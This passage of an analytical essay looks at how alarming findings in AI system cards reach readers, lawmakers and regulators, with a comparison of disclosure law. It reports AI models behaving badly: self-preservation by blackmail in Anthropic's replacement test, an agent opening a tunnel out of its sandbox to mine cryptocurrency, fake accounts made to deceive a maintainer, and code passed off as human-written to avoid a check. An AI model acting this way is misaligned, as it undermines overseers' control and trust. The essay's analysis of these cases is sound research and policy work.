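The third finding was a policy that no incident had drawn attention to. The June card described safeguards that would silently weaken Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models. Readers found the passage within hours, and Jonathon Ready's objection and Simon Willison's long excerpt helped to spread it. Within about two days, Anthropic had apologised and changed the policy.

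The readers' objections very likely caused the change, because the company apologised. It would have had nothing to apologise for if it had revised the safeguard that week by coincidence.

This passage was much drier than a story about an escape, but it affected the people reading it. Many people who open a system card on release day build or study AI systems, and some use Claude for that work, so they had reason to look for limits on what the model would do for them. They were also angry that the safeguard was secret, because a developer who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or the safeguard had limited the model.

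The card was therefore probably the only way for most users to find out, which is a point in favour of long cards, at least when the people affected read them. The episode also shows developers that candour can draw criticism, since Anthropic was criticised for a practice it had chosen to disclose.

### Comparing the cases

The entries for expert readers and vividness in this table are rough judgements, since nobody counted the readers of any of these documents.

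| | ROME | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before wide notice | 65 days | Almost none | Hours |
| Length of the document | Just over 30 pages before the appendix | 244 pages | 319 pages |
| Placement | About a page in a section on training data | Main text, with details in footnotes | One passage in the card |
| Expert readers in the first days | Probably few | Many | Many |
| People directly affected | Alibaba's own team | The researcher running the test | Developers using Claude to build AI models |
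| Vividness | High | Very high | Low |

The number of readers fits the delays best. Under the reader model, anyone who reached ROME's passage may have been fairly likely to notice it, but too few people reached it. Anthropic's cards had so many readers that someone was likely to notice even a passage that most readers would miss.

Vivid details seem to help a story spread mainly after someone has found it and passed it on, since they can't attract people who never open the document. ROME's story drew 1.7 million views in March, though it had been just as vivid in January. The Fable 5 passage wasn't very vivid, but it spread because so many of its readers had something to lose.

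Three cases are too few to separate these causes. Alibaba's report differed from Anthropic's cards in company, audience, subject and publication date, as well as in number of readers. ROME's section heading may also have put some readers off. The comparison does show that a finding doesn't always stay hidden longest in the longest document.

### The work of relay readers

Some readers wait for Anthropic's system cards and relay what they find. They have to choose which pages to read, remember what the last card contained, recognise a bad result, find an extract that makes sense on its own, and explain it to people who know less than they do.

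Reporters have to do all this on release day. A newsletter writer such as Zvi Mowshowitz has more space and readers who accept very long posts, but needs more time to write. The two therefore tend to pick out different findings. A reporter is more likely to choose the sandbox escape, which can be told in full in one paragraph. A change in a test result from one model to the next is more useful to someone who has followed several cards and can explain why the change matters.

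No comparable group seems to have been waiting for Alibaba's report. One LessWrong commenter's explanation for the delay is probably right: the incident was an anecdote in the safety section of a capabilities paper from a less famous AI company, and most readers skip such sections because most are boilerplate. Skipping them nearly always saves time, but it also means readers miss the rare section that reports something extraordinary.

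The people who eventually relayed the ROME finding may also have had a special interest in it. Long's company works on decentralised AI, and Adams's covers cryptocurrency. The mining gave the finding a second audience, people interested in cryptocurrency as well as AI. If the agent had opened the same tunnel without mining cryptocurrency, a security specialist would have found it almost as alarming, but it might have taken much longer to come to light.

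A reader who passes on an extract can also leave out evidence. Long's screenshot preserved the team's exact words, which protected people from a careless paraphrase. But it left out the surrounding pages, including those on how the team used other models to prepare data, which are the main reason to doubt that ROME was responsible. Someone had to go back to the full report to raise that doubt, and by then the story already named ROME.

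### Findings that nobody has listed

The table can only include findings that eventually surfaced, as these three did. Someone in the LessWrong discussion wondered what else might be sitting in unpopular research papers. A list of discovered cases can't show that, and it is also misleading in other ways.

Studying only the findings that people noticed makes delays look shorter than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers publish 100 alarming findings in a year. People notice 60 within a week and another 20 within six months, and never notice the remaining 20. Anyone studying the 80 known cases would conclude that people notice 75% of findings within a week, when the true figure is 60%. A list of known cases made the day before Long's post would not have included ROME.

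Selection can also create false patterns. Suppose half of all findings are vivid, half directly affect the people who read about them, and the two traits are unrelated. If a finding surfaces only when it has at least one of the traits, every dull finding that surfaces will affect its readers, but only half of the vivid ones will. Vivid findings will then seem less likely to affect readers than dull ones, only because the quarter of findings with neither trait is missing. The contrast between the vivid ROME story and the dry Fable 5 passage could partly come from this kind of selection.

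Public databases of AI incidents that depend on news reports have the same weakness, because they can't list a finding until somebody writes an article about it. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor, with an AI-generated summary. It is dated March 7, 2026, which is the day after Long's post, not the date of Alibaba's report. Its explanation for listing the incident refers to a news article and begins with a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, which Axios had also mentioned in its story about ROME.

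### How to estimate the rest

A better study would start from the documents and work towards the coverage. Researchers would list every system card, risk report and technical report that a chosen group of developers published over, say, 18 months. Leaving out technical reports would miss cases like ROME. They would then divide the documents into short passages and pick some at random, without checking which had already been in the news.

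Most passages would contain nothing alarming, so the researchers would have to review a large number. They could use an AI model to flag likely ones and have people check a random sample of the rest. Suppose the model flags 600 of 10,000 passages, and specialists judge 180 of those to be alarming. The specialists then read 1,000 of the 9,400 unflagged passages and find two more. That suggests the model missed about 19 alarming passages in total and caught roughly 90% of them. The estimate of 19 would be very uncertain, though, because it is based on only two findings.

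The specialists shouldn't know which findings had attracted attention, because people may judge a famous result more alarming than an obscure one. The researchers could remove the names of companies and models, but the passage about the sandwich would still be recognisable, so they could also ask the specialists to mark any passage they recognised. At least two specialists should rate each passage on a scale instead of answering yes or no, so that the researchers could see whether the results depended on the cutoff they chose for "alarming".

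Next, they would search news stories, newsletters, forums and social media, in several languages, for coverage of each finding within a period fixed in advance. ROME would count as unnoticed after 60 days but noticed after 90, so it would be best to report results for several periods. They should also record whether the coverage kept the important qualifications, since a story without them reports a different finding.

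Suppose the sample contains 200 alarming findings and the search turns up no coverage for 60 of them. The estimated share that nobody passed on is 30%, plus or minus about six percentage points. But searches miss things, especially deleted posts and screenshots without searchable text. The researchers could test their search on findings they knew someone had covered. If it found 90% of those, the estimated share with coverage would rise from 70% to about 78%, and the share without coverage would fall to about 22%.

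The most useful result would be a comparison of how alarming the covered and uncovered findings are. If the specialists rated nearly all of the uncovered ones as mild, relay readers would be doing their job well, and even a large number of unread passages would matter little. Similar ratings for both groups would suggest that attention depends mostly on factors other than danger, such as the company's fame or the page number. Researchers could start to separate those influences with 200 findings, but not with three hand-picked cases.

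There is an easier way to get a rough count of the alarming findings in one document. Two people read the same card and list the alarming findings separately. Suppose one lists 20, the other lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader caught half of the first reader's findings, so if the two worked independently, the second reader's 15 should be about half of all the alarming findings in the card. The total is then about 30, and since the two readers listed 25 between them, about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

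However, two readers of a system card are unlikely to be independent. If both skip the appendix, the calculation will leave out the findings there, and the true number still unlisted will be higher than five. Random sampling avoids this problem because someone has to read the pages that everyone else skips.

Neither method can detect a finding that the developer left out, or tell whether somebody noticed a passage and acted on it privately. If the researchers came across an alarming finding with no coverage, the responsible choice would be to publish it as an example. Publishing it would draw attention to it, so they should finish measuring coverage first. If the finding seemed urgent, they would have to tell people straight away, even if that made the study slightly less tidy.

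## How findings reach lawmakers and regulators

Lawmakers may hear about an alarming finding from the news, a newsletter or a witness at a hearing, especially if it makes a good story. A law or agreement may also require the developer to report the finding to the government, depending on which findings the rules cover.

### The blackmail test goes to Congress

The clearest example of the first route began in May 2025, with a short subsection of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new model as more capable and as sharing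 Opus 4's values.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few alternatives to blackmail. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* kept this detail, describing a "carefully constructed scenario" that left the model "with no other options", but still treated the result as a warning sign.

Headlines had less room to explain that the blackmail happened in a test, and someone who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that a real engineer had received a threat. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* mentioned tests only in its first sentence. Nolan's (2025) Fortune story, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, referred to a "fictional test" just below the headline. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opened with the model's ability to blackmail people "when faced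 with shutdown". Quartz quoted the card and explained that the company and the supervisor were fictional.

About five weeks after the card came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, described the finding to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He called the test an "extreme experimental situation" and added that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He used the example to argue that the United States could manage such risks at home but not in China, and that Congress should fund more testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

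*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, shows that Representative Neal Dunn had read about the test in Clark's own newsletter. Dunn was briefly unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, but he stressed that this was an experiment. He then said he was concerned that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

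Clark replied that Dunn shouldn't be worried, because AI companies "do this safety research and publish it openly". After a further answer about models with hidden triggers, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Clark had a point about publishing, since Congress can't discuss a result that a Chinese developer keeps to itself. But publication protects people only if somebody reads the result and acts on it.

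Clark also described the frequency of the blackmail differently from the card. Anthropic wrote in the card that the model would "often" attempt it in these scenarios. Clark told the committee that it happened "in some scenarios", and later warned against letting a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" design its successor. No single word for the frequency is accurate unless the test conditions are also stated. "Very occasionally" is much too low for the test and, on Clark's own evidence, too high for ordinary use.

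Another member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked about a newer Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex could let a man called Kyle die to avoid being replaced. Clark said the company put its models in "edge-case scenarios" and sometimes had to study what they did. Krishnamoorthi pressed for a yes and Clark gave one, but neither mentioned that Kyle was fictional.

### The same test in a California bill

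Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the blackmail finding as evidence in two analyses of SB 53, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models. In the first, *SB 53* (2025), dated July 16, they called it "an even more troubling case" than several others and wrote that "the model blackmailed the engineer". In the second, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on September 11, they changed this to "indicated an intent to blackmail". The finding can't have prompted the bill, because AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates the proposal to January 7, months before the card.

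The first version overstates what happened, because there was no real engineer to blackmail. The second slightly understates it, because the model went beyond intent and made threats within the scenario. The table compares these versions with the accounts Congress heard.

| Account | Includes the fact that it was a test? | Includes the fictional setting? | Includes the lack of other options? |
|---|---|---|---|
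| Clark's testimony | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dunn's question | Yes | No | No |
| Committee analysis, July | Yes | No | No |
| Committee analysis, September | Yes | No | No |

All four conveyed better than the headlines that this was an experiment, but they left out its design. A lawmaker who hears only that a model tried blackmail in a test may imagine a trial of ordinary office work. Anthropic tested only what the model would do when it had a strong reason to use blackmail and almost no other options.

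Committee staff cited page 27 of the card, so they probably consulted the original. In their own analyses, the passage was also easy to miss. It is on page 16 of the July analysis and page 14 of the September one, and neither opening synopsis mentions it. At the September hearing, the chair allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes apiece, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), so a member who had skipped page 14 had little chance of hearing about it there.

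Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also mentioned worrying behaviour in tests of Claude 4 while supporting the bill in an interview for KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. As in Congress, the developer that published the finding helped bring it to policymakers. Without the developer's help, a finding has to be interesting enough for someone else to pass it on. The other system card example in the committee's passage is also a story, in which GPT-4 pretends to be visually impaired so that a human will solve a puzzle for it.

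### What California and New York require

A reporting law could make the vividness of a finding matter less. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

When one of these larger companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with "summaries" of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's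 or user's control.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. This requirement applies to the report as a whole. A developer also complies if it publishes the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card", and nothing in this wording requires the information to appear early in the card.

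SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A summary that omitted the worst result might break that rule, but one that included it in a dull sentence halfway down probably wouldn't.

The July draft would have required developers to publish the results of risk assessments rather than summaries, as well as public versions of assessments of models they use internally. It would also have required them to disclose any limits they had placed on an outside evaluator's freedom to publish. METR voluntarily disclosed such a limit when it revealed that OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. By September, legislators had removed these requirements, along with a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee's staff said the changes were a response to the bill's opponents.

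Even the bill's July draft did not require developers to put the most serious result first. Its supporters were mainly worried about concealment. The expert group whose advice shaped the bill had compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. Mandatory disclosure is a sensible response to concealment, but a company can still publish a finding where few people will see it.

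SB 53 comes closer to requiring prominence for "critical safety incidents". A developer must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form calls for an explanation of why the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. An official who receives the report doesn't have to find the incident in a long card or work out that it matters.

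New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but requires faster incident reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, the transparency rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same provision on system cards as California's law and nearly the same definition of an incident.

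### Findings that would not count as incidents

That definition is narrow. An event qualifies only if it is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

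Legislators' staff cited the blackmail result in support of SB 53, but a developer could almost certainly leave it out of its incident reports because it came from an evaluation in which nobody could get hurt.

The lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters probably wouldn't qualify either, since a missing safeguard is on the list only if harm follows. Mythos 5 created fake accounts during the UK AI Security Institute's tests to deceive a software maintainer, not Anthropic, and the attempt did no real-world harm.

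Claude's attempt to pass off its own code as a human's is a closer case, because the model was trying to avoid a check on its work. If this happened outside a test, Anthropic would have to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and could reasonably decide that it didn't. The July draft of SB 53 didn't include that risk condition, so the company would have had less room to leave the incident out of its reports.

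There are good reasons for the state laws to exclude evaluations from required reporting. Developers run evaluations to provoke bad behaviour, and having to report every instance within days could flood the office with results or discourage companies from testing. But most of the alarming findings in system cards come from these tests, so the reports cover a small number of actual emergencies, and most early signs of trouble remain in the card.

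### The European and White House commitments

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies more on private reporting. Companies that sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report on each of their most powerful models, normally by the time they release it. They must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. They must also include available reports from outside evaluators, which gives officials some protection against a one-sided summary by the developer.

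Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of these models since August 2026. Under the Code, signatories need to publish only a "summarised version" of the Model Report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Requiring a company to state what would undermine its case pushes it to pick out the facts that matter most. But the Code doesn't require a ranked list, so a company could still describe its most alarming result in the middle of a long report.

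The newest American commitments are part of a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline is for reporting findings. An auditor may see results that never reach a system card, but the public will benefit only if the auditor can publish them or make the company publish them.

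| | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer provides | Must serious findings stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | In force | Public summaries at release | No, only be included |
| SB 53, incident report | In force | Report to a state office within 15 days | Yes, but few findings qualify |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Public summaries at release, incident reports within 72 hours | Same as SB 53 |
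| EU Code | In force for companies that sign | Model Report to the AI Office, normally by release | No, but the company must state what would undermine its case |
| White House commitments | Deadlines approaching | Safety teams, outside auditors and internal controls | The deadlines don't address this |

None of these rules fixes the place of a warning within a document, as rules for medicine labels do.

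### Who has to read what arrives

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers submit. It doesn't require any official to read the transparency reports that developers post on their own websites, or the summaries that large developers send the office, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The RAISE Act has the same gap, so a system card can satisfy both laws even if nobody in government reads it.

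Just reading the cards wouldn't require a large staff. At an ordinary speed, one person would need less than a working week to read the 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected. Even if the technical parts tripled the reading time, one specialist could finish in a month.

Checking a card's claims is much harder than reading them. Clark told Congress that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test an outside model for a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. At that rate, one government team would need more than two years to run this one check on the 28 models on Free Systems' website. An official who can't test a model has to rely on the developer's account of it.

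Funding for this work is uneven. New York will charge large developers the cost of administering its law, so its new office should have some money for specialists. The California committee's list of SB 53's provisions includes no such charge, and the Office of Emergency Services also handles wildfires and earthquakes. At the federal level, Representative Jill Tokuda said in the June 2025 hearing that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was facing cuts of up to 20% of its workforce and more than $325 million. Those cuts were proposals, so they don't show how many people CAISI has now, but its budget was in doubt while Anthropic was asking Congress to give it more to do.

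Someone might argue that public attention matters much less once a regulator has a duty to read, because one expert who reads everything can replace many people who skim. In the invented example from earlier, 50 readers each have a 2% chance of catching a finding, which gives a 64% chance that at least one of them does. A single official with a 90% chance does better, and that chance doesn't depend on whether the finding is vivid.

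The argument is strong when the official sees the full results, but weaker when the official sees a summary written by the developer. If the summary has only a 60% chance of including the finding in a recognisable form, the official's chance of catching it falls to 54%, below that of the 50 casual readers. Even a perfectly careful official could not exceed 60%. A summary can also depart from the evaluator's findings without anyone lying, as Anthropic's account of Eleos's welfare assessment did. The state laws don't require developers to print an evaluator's findings alongside their own account.

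California exempts incident reports from its public records act, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Confidentiality is reasonable because a report could reveal a security weakness, but it also means that no newsletter author or rival researcher can catch the mistake if an official misjudges an incident. The public will get anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

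A regulator also needs some way to act on a finding. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to publish or report, misleading the public and breaking the company's own safety framework. Honestly reporting an alarming result is not a violation, so a New York official who reads about one may be able to do little more than tell someone else in government. The European Commission has more power, because it can require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

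## When a published fact counts as a warning

A developer can meet its reporting duties under California's and New York's laws with a system card that no official reads. Whether it has also warned anyone depends on what counts as a warning, and even professionals haven't settled that. American intelligence agencies treat warning as one of their main jobs, but *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) describes a field without agreed terms, in which agencies can misunderstand one another.

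Two views of when a published fact counts as a warning matter most for system cards. On the publication view, a developer warns people by publishing a dangerous fact where they can read it. On the reception view, the developer has warned people only once they have received the fact and understood that it calls for a decision.

### The case for publication

A driver who misses a road sign while looking at a phone can't complain that nobody warned them about the bend, because the highway authority put up the sign and the driver had a duty to look. Readers of system cards arguably have duties too, especially if they are paid to know about AI or are about to rely on a model for something important.

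Courts sometimes count a published fact as a warning even when it was easy to miss. Delaware Litigation's *No equitable relief for missed notice of meeting* (2006) describes a dispute over a shareholder meeting that a company had announced inconspicuously in a press release. The court didn't approve of the announcement, but found that a diligent reader would have seen it, especially a sophisticated hedge fund analyst.

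A card also doesn't need many readers if it has the right ones. One virologist who understands a biological test is more useful than many people who skim it, and can tell others about the problem. Readers found the hidden safeguard in the June card for Fable 5 within hours.

Publication also creates a dated record of what Alibaba knew. If an agent at another company later opens a tunnel out of its sandbox, investigators will be able to show that the industry could have read about ROME from December 31, 2025.

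The best argument for the publication view is that it is fair to developers, who control what they publish but not who reads it or what else is in the news that week. On the reception view, Alibaba's report became a warning to the public in March only because a stranger posted a screenshot, although the researchers had done nothing new. The reception view also seems to reward laziness, because an official who never opens a system card could truthfully say the developer gave no warning.

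### The case for reception

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that a speaker hasn't warned an audience unless it hears the words and takes them in a certain sense. Someone who shouts "Ice!" at a skater out of earshot has only tried to warn the skater. The audience doesn't have to believe the warning, though. A burglar who reads a sign about guard dogs and decides the owner is bluffing has still been warned.

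Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, reached a similar view from experience. In *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook she wrote in the early 1970s that was classified for decades, she held that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". The policymaker must also know that it is a warning. In *Warning Intelligence*, a shorter work from 1987, she added that decision-makers need to trust the people warning them enough to act.

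Grabo also described a meeting of intelligence staff where someone mentioned that analysts using her method had correctly forecast the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 and China's later intervention. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". Grabo called the reply unintentionally humorous, but thought it described much of the problem.

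Grabo's two accounts of 1950 seem to conflict, since she wrote in *Warning Intelligence* that the North Korean attack had largely surprised the intelligence agencies. Both can be true, because a few analysts may have seen the attack coming while their agencies, and the officials who relied on them, did not. This is a problem for the argument that one expert reader is enough. Grabo thought that in probably every warning failure, some people had been right but had not been given an adequate hearing.

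The purpose of a warning also favours the reception view, because people want warnings so that they can act before the harm happens. A dated record helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't protect people who didn't know about it in time. The Boeing engineers gave the sizes of the debris and the test pieces on the Columbia slide, which helped the accident investigators but not the crew.

Grabo's requirement of confidence is stronger than the reception view needs. An official who understands a finding, considers it and decides to do nothing has been warned, even if the decision is a bad one. Confidence is necessary for a warning to succeed, but if it were necessary for something to count as a warning, a developer would have warned only the people who agreed with it.

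### A warning shot as a conclusion

Many people say they will take AI risk seriously after a "warning shot", an incident that reveals a danger without doing great harm. Gwern's essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that they may never see one, because "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The essay discusses Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Some people saw a model attempting manipulation, while others saw a funny bug that Microsoft could easily patch.

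By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can conclude either that it was a close call or that the danger must be exaggerated, since everyone is fine. Early attempts at deception by a weak model will also tend to look clumsy, and even endearing. Gwern compares them to a small child threatening to kill someone, which adults find funny because they expect the child to grow into a normal adult. Nobody has the same reason to be confident about how AI models will develop.

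Gwern's argument is a problem for the view that publishing a finding counts as a warning, because publishing an observation doesn't tell readers what to conclude from it. Alibaba's firewall logs recorded network traffic, but readers had to infer that other companies' agents might produce similar traffic.

The reception view has a problem if it counts a finding as a warning only when the audience draws the right conclusion, because an audience could then prevent any finding from being a warning by never drawing that conclusion. Gwern describes the circular version of this view as a promise to be convinced by whatever event turns out to be convincing. The view avoids this circularity only if understanding a warning requires less than being convinced by it. A reader has to see that someone responsible should decide whether to act on the finding, but may still think the right decision is to carry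 on.

### How courts judge a disclosure

Courts have decided similar questions about company documents, product labels and medicines. They usually ask whether a reasonable reader would have understood the fact from the way it was presented, not whether it was available somewhere or whether the person who complained had noticed it.

In American securities law, a company's duty to disclose a fact depends partly on whether the fact is "material". In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about a shareholder vote, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company had left out something material if there was a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give the missing fact weight when they voted, even if it wouldn't change their vote. The Court rejected a lower court's broader test, which covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

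Under the "buried facts" doctrine, a company's disclosure of a material fact is inadequate if its presentation conceals or obscures that fact, as Judge Rosenn explained in the federal appeals case Werner v. Werner (2001). A company can do this by hiding the fact in a very long document, or by scattering related facts so that a reasonable shareholder wouldn't realise what they mean together.

In one of Rosenn's examples, a 200-page merger document had an adviser's opinion that the deal was fair on page 2, in bold, but the directors' conflicts of interest were in appendices near the end. In another, a prospectus opened by promising shareholders "similar" voting rights, and only the second-to-last page revealed that the deal would substantially weaken those rights.

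The doctrine has limits. In *Irving Kas, et al., Appellants v. Financial General Bankshares, Inc., et al*, Judge Wald (1986) rejected a complaint that a bank had buried some of two directors' ties to its buyers in annexes. The main text already made clear that the two were close to the buyers, so there was no real danger that a reasonable reader would miss it. The bank also didn't have to use the phrase "potential conflict of interest", because companies don't have to label or comment on facts whose importance is obvious.

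That last condition matters for AI because most readers can't see why "chain-of-thought controllability" is a problem, whereas a shareholder can see the problem with a director working for both sides of a deal. Under the same standard, developers would have a stronger duty to explain technical findings than the bank had to explain its directors' jobs.

*Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) describes two Delaware decisions, issued 15 days apart in March 2017, that show how hard it is to decide when a published fact counts as a warning. In the first, the court accepted that an investment bank had adequately disclosed its stake in a company by listing it in a separate 319-page filing, about as long as Anthropic's June card.

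In the second case, shareholders could have worked out an adviser's fee of about $5.6 million only by finding a figure of $14.025 million in one document and then learning, about 100 pages into another, that the adviser's affiliate was providing 40% of the financing. The court stopped the shareholder vote because a reader would expect to find all the important facts about an adviser's conflicts "in plain English in one place".

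Greco reconciles the decisions by looking at how important the fact was and where shareholders would expect to find it. The bank in the first case had a larger stake in its own client than in the other company, so its interests gave shareholders less reason to worry. Investors also know that such filings list a bank's holdings. But there is no precise rule, and judges sometimes let companies leave arithmetic to readers. In Werner, the court accepted that shareholders could calculate how much managers would gain from a change to a stock plan from figures in old annual reports.

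The law on product warnings comes closer to testing whether people will notice a warning, because manufacturers have to expect busy or careless customers. In Spruill v. Boyle-Midway (1962), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a furniture polish manufacturer after a baby drank the polish and died. The label had a fire warning in red capitals, but the statement that the polish could be harmful if swallowed was in much smaller print, after the directions for use.

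Under the Spruill test, a warning's form must be likely to catch the attention of a reasonably careful person in the circumstances in which people use the product. Its content must be understandable to the average user and give a fair idea of how serious the danger is. Placement, size and force therefore all matter. "May be harmful" can be accurate and still too mild for a product that kills children. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) likewise tells courts to consider a warning's content, how intensely it is expressed and who is likely to use the product.

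American regulators set rules for how prominently prescription medicine labels must display serious risks, rather than leaving this to a later lawsuit. Under the federal labelling rule, 21 CFR 201.57, the Food and Drug Administration can require a boxed warning for serious risks, particularly those that may lead to death or serious injury. The box must have a heading in capitals that includes the word "WARNING", a brief explanation of the risk and a reference to the fuller discussion. It appears at the start of the full prescribing information, and a version of no more than 20 lines appears in the highlights at the top of the label.

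All these rules rely on a known reader with a known decision to make. A shareholder decides how to vote, a parent decides where to keep the polish, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe. System cards lack such a reader because customers, rivals, researchers and officials all read them, and a finding that is vital to one group may be irrelevant to another. A developer can't judge whether it has presented a finding clearly enough until it decides who needs it and for what.

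### An old story on the front page

People don't always respond to an important fact wherever it appears, though defenders of the publication view can argue that they do. The finance scholars Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev describe a counterexample in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001).

On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the New York Times published a front-page story about two experimental drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, had rights to the drugs. Its shares had closed at $12.063 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday, closed near $52, and closed above $30 for the next three weeks. Other biotechnology shares rose too. According to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998), EntreMed's 330% rise added $509 million to its market value in a day.

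Nature had published the central finding more than five months before the article, and newspapers, including the New York Times, had covered it. The Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs* reported that EntreMed's finance chief said the shares had soared because the article made more people aware of the research. CNNfn still described the result in mice as news, as Axios later did with the ROME report.

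The shares rose 28% to $15.25 when the Nature paper came out, but that gain had disappeared by the Friday before the front-page story. People who followed the company had therefore already reacted to the finding, though modestly. The front page brought in a much larger group, and their reaction was many times bigger.

The Times story arguably contained some new information. It quoted the Nobel laureate James Watson predicting that the lead scientist would cure cancer within two years, though Watson later disputed the quote. Readers may also infer from a story's place on the front page that somebody knowledgeable considers it important. But the laboratory evidence had not changed, and neither a quote nor an editor's judgement seems enough to justify more than quadrupling a company's value.

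EntreMed is good evidence that people can overlook important published facts, but it gives little reason to think that making a fact more prominent improves people's judgement. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the public had become "overly excited", and the drugs never became the cure that many people expected. A developer that puts a frightening result on page 2 of a system card may likewise get a bigger reaction without helping readers judge the result better.

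### ROME before March 6

The ROME passage was public for 65 days before it drew much notice. On the publication view, Alibaba's researchers had already warned the AI community on New Year's Eve by describing the incident frankly in the main text. Anyone running similar agents could have read it, and no rule required the team to do even that much.

On the reception view, the researchers had only tried to warn the community, because they asked for attention and got almost none. Other companies whose agents could run code might have checked their own networks in January if they had known. There is no evidence that the delay caused harm, but nobody could have known in January whether it would.

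The results under the legal tests are mixed. The researchers praised their sandbox long before they disclosed the escape, much like the prospectus that promised similar voting rights at the front and withdrew them near the end. But they described the incident bluntly and in one place, in a document of moderate length, so a court would probably not consider it buried under the securities doctrine. The passage does worse on the Spruill test because its heading, which was about data composition, was unlikely to catch the attention of anyone worried about agents escaping.

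The answer also depends on the audience. Alibaba's team was warned when the firewall raised alarms, and it investigated. Any specialists who read page 15 in January were warned too, but most AI developers, officials and members of the public were not. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, and the ROME case fell somewhere in between on any day after December 31.

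A developer can deserve credit for candour even if most of the people who need its finding remain unwarned, so the publication and reception views conflict less than they seem to. The publication view is mostly about whether the researchers did their part. They largely did, although they could easily have added a line to the abstract. The reception view is about whether other people could protect themselves, and before March 6 hardly any of them could.

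### When every finding has a flag

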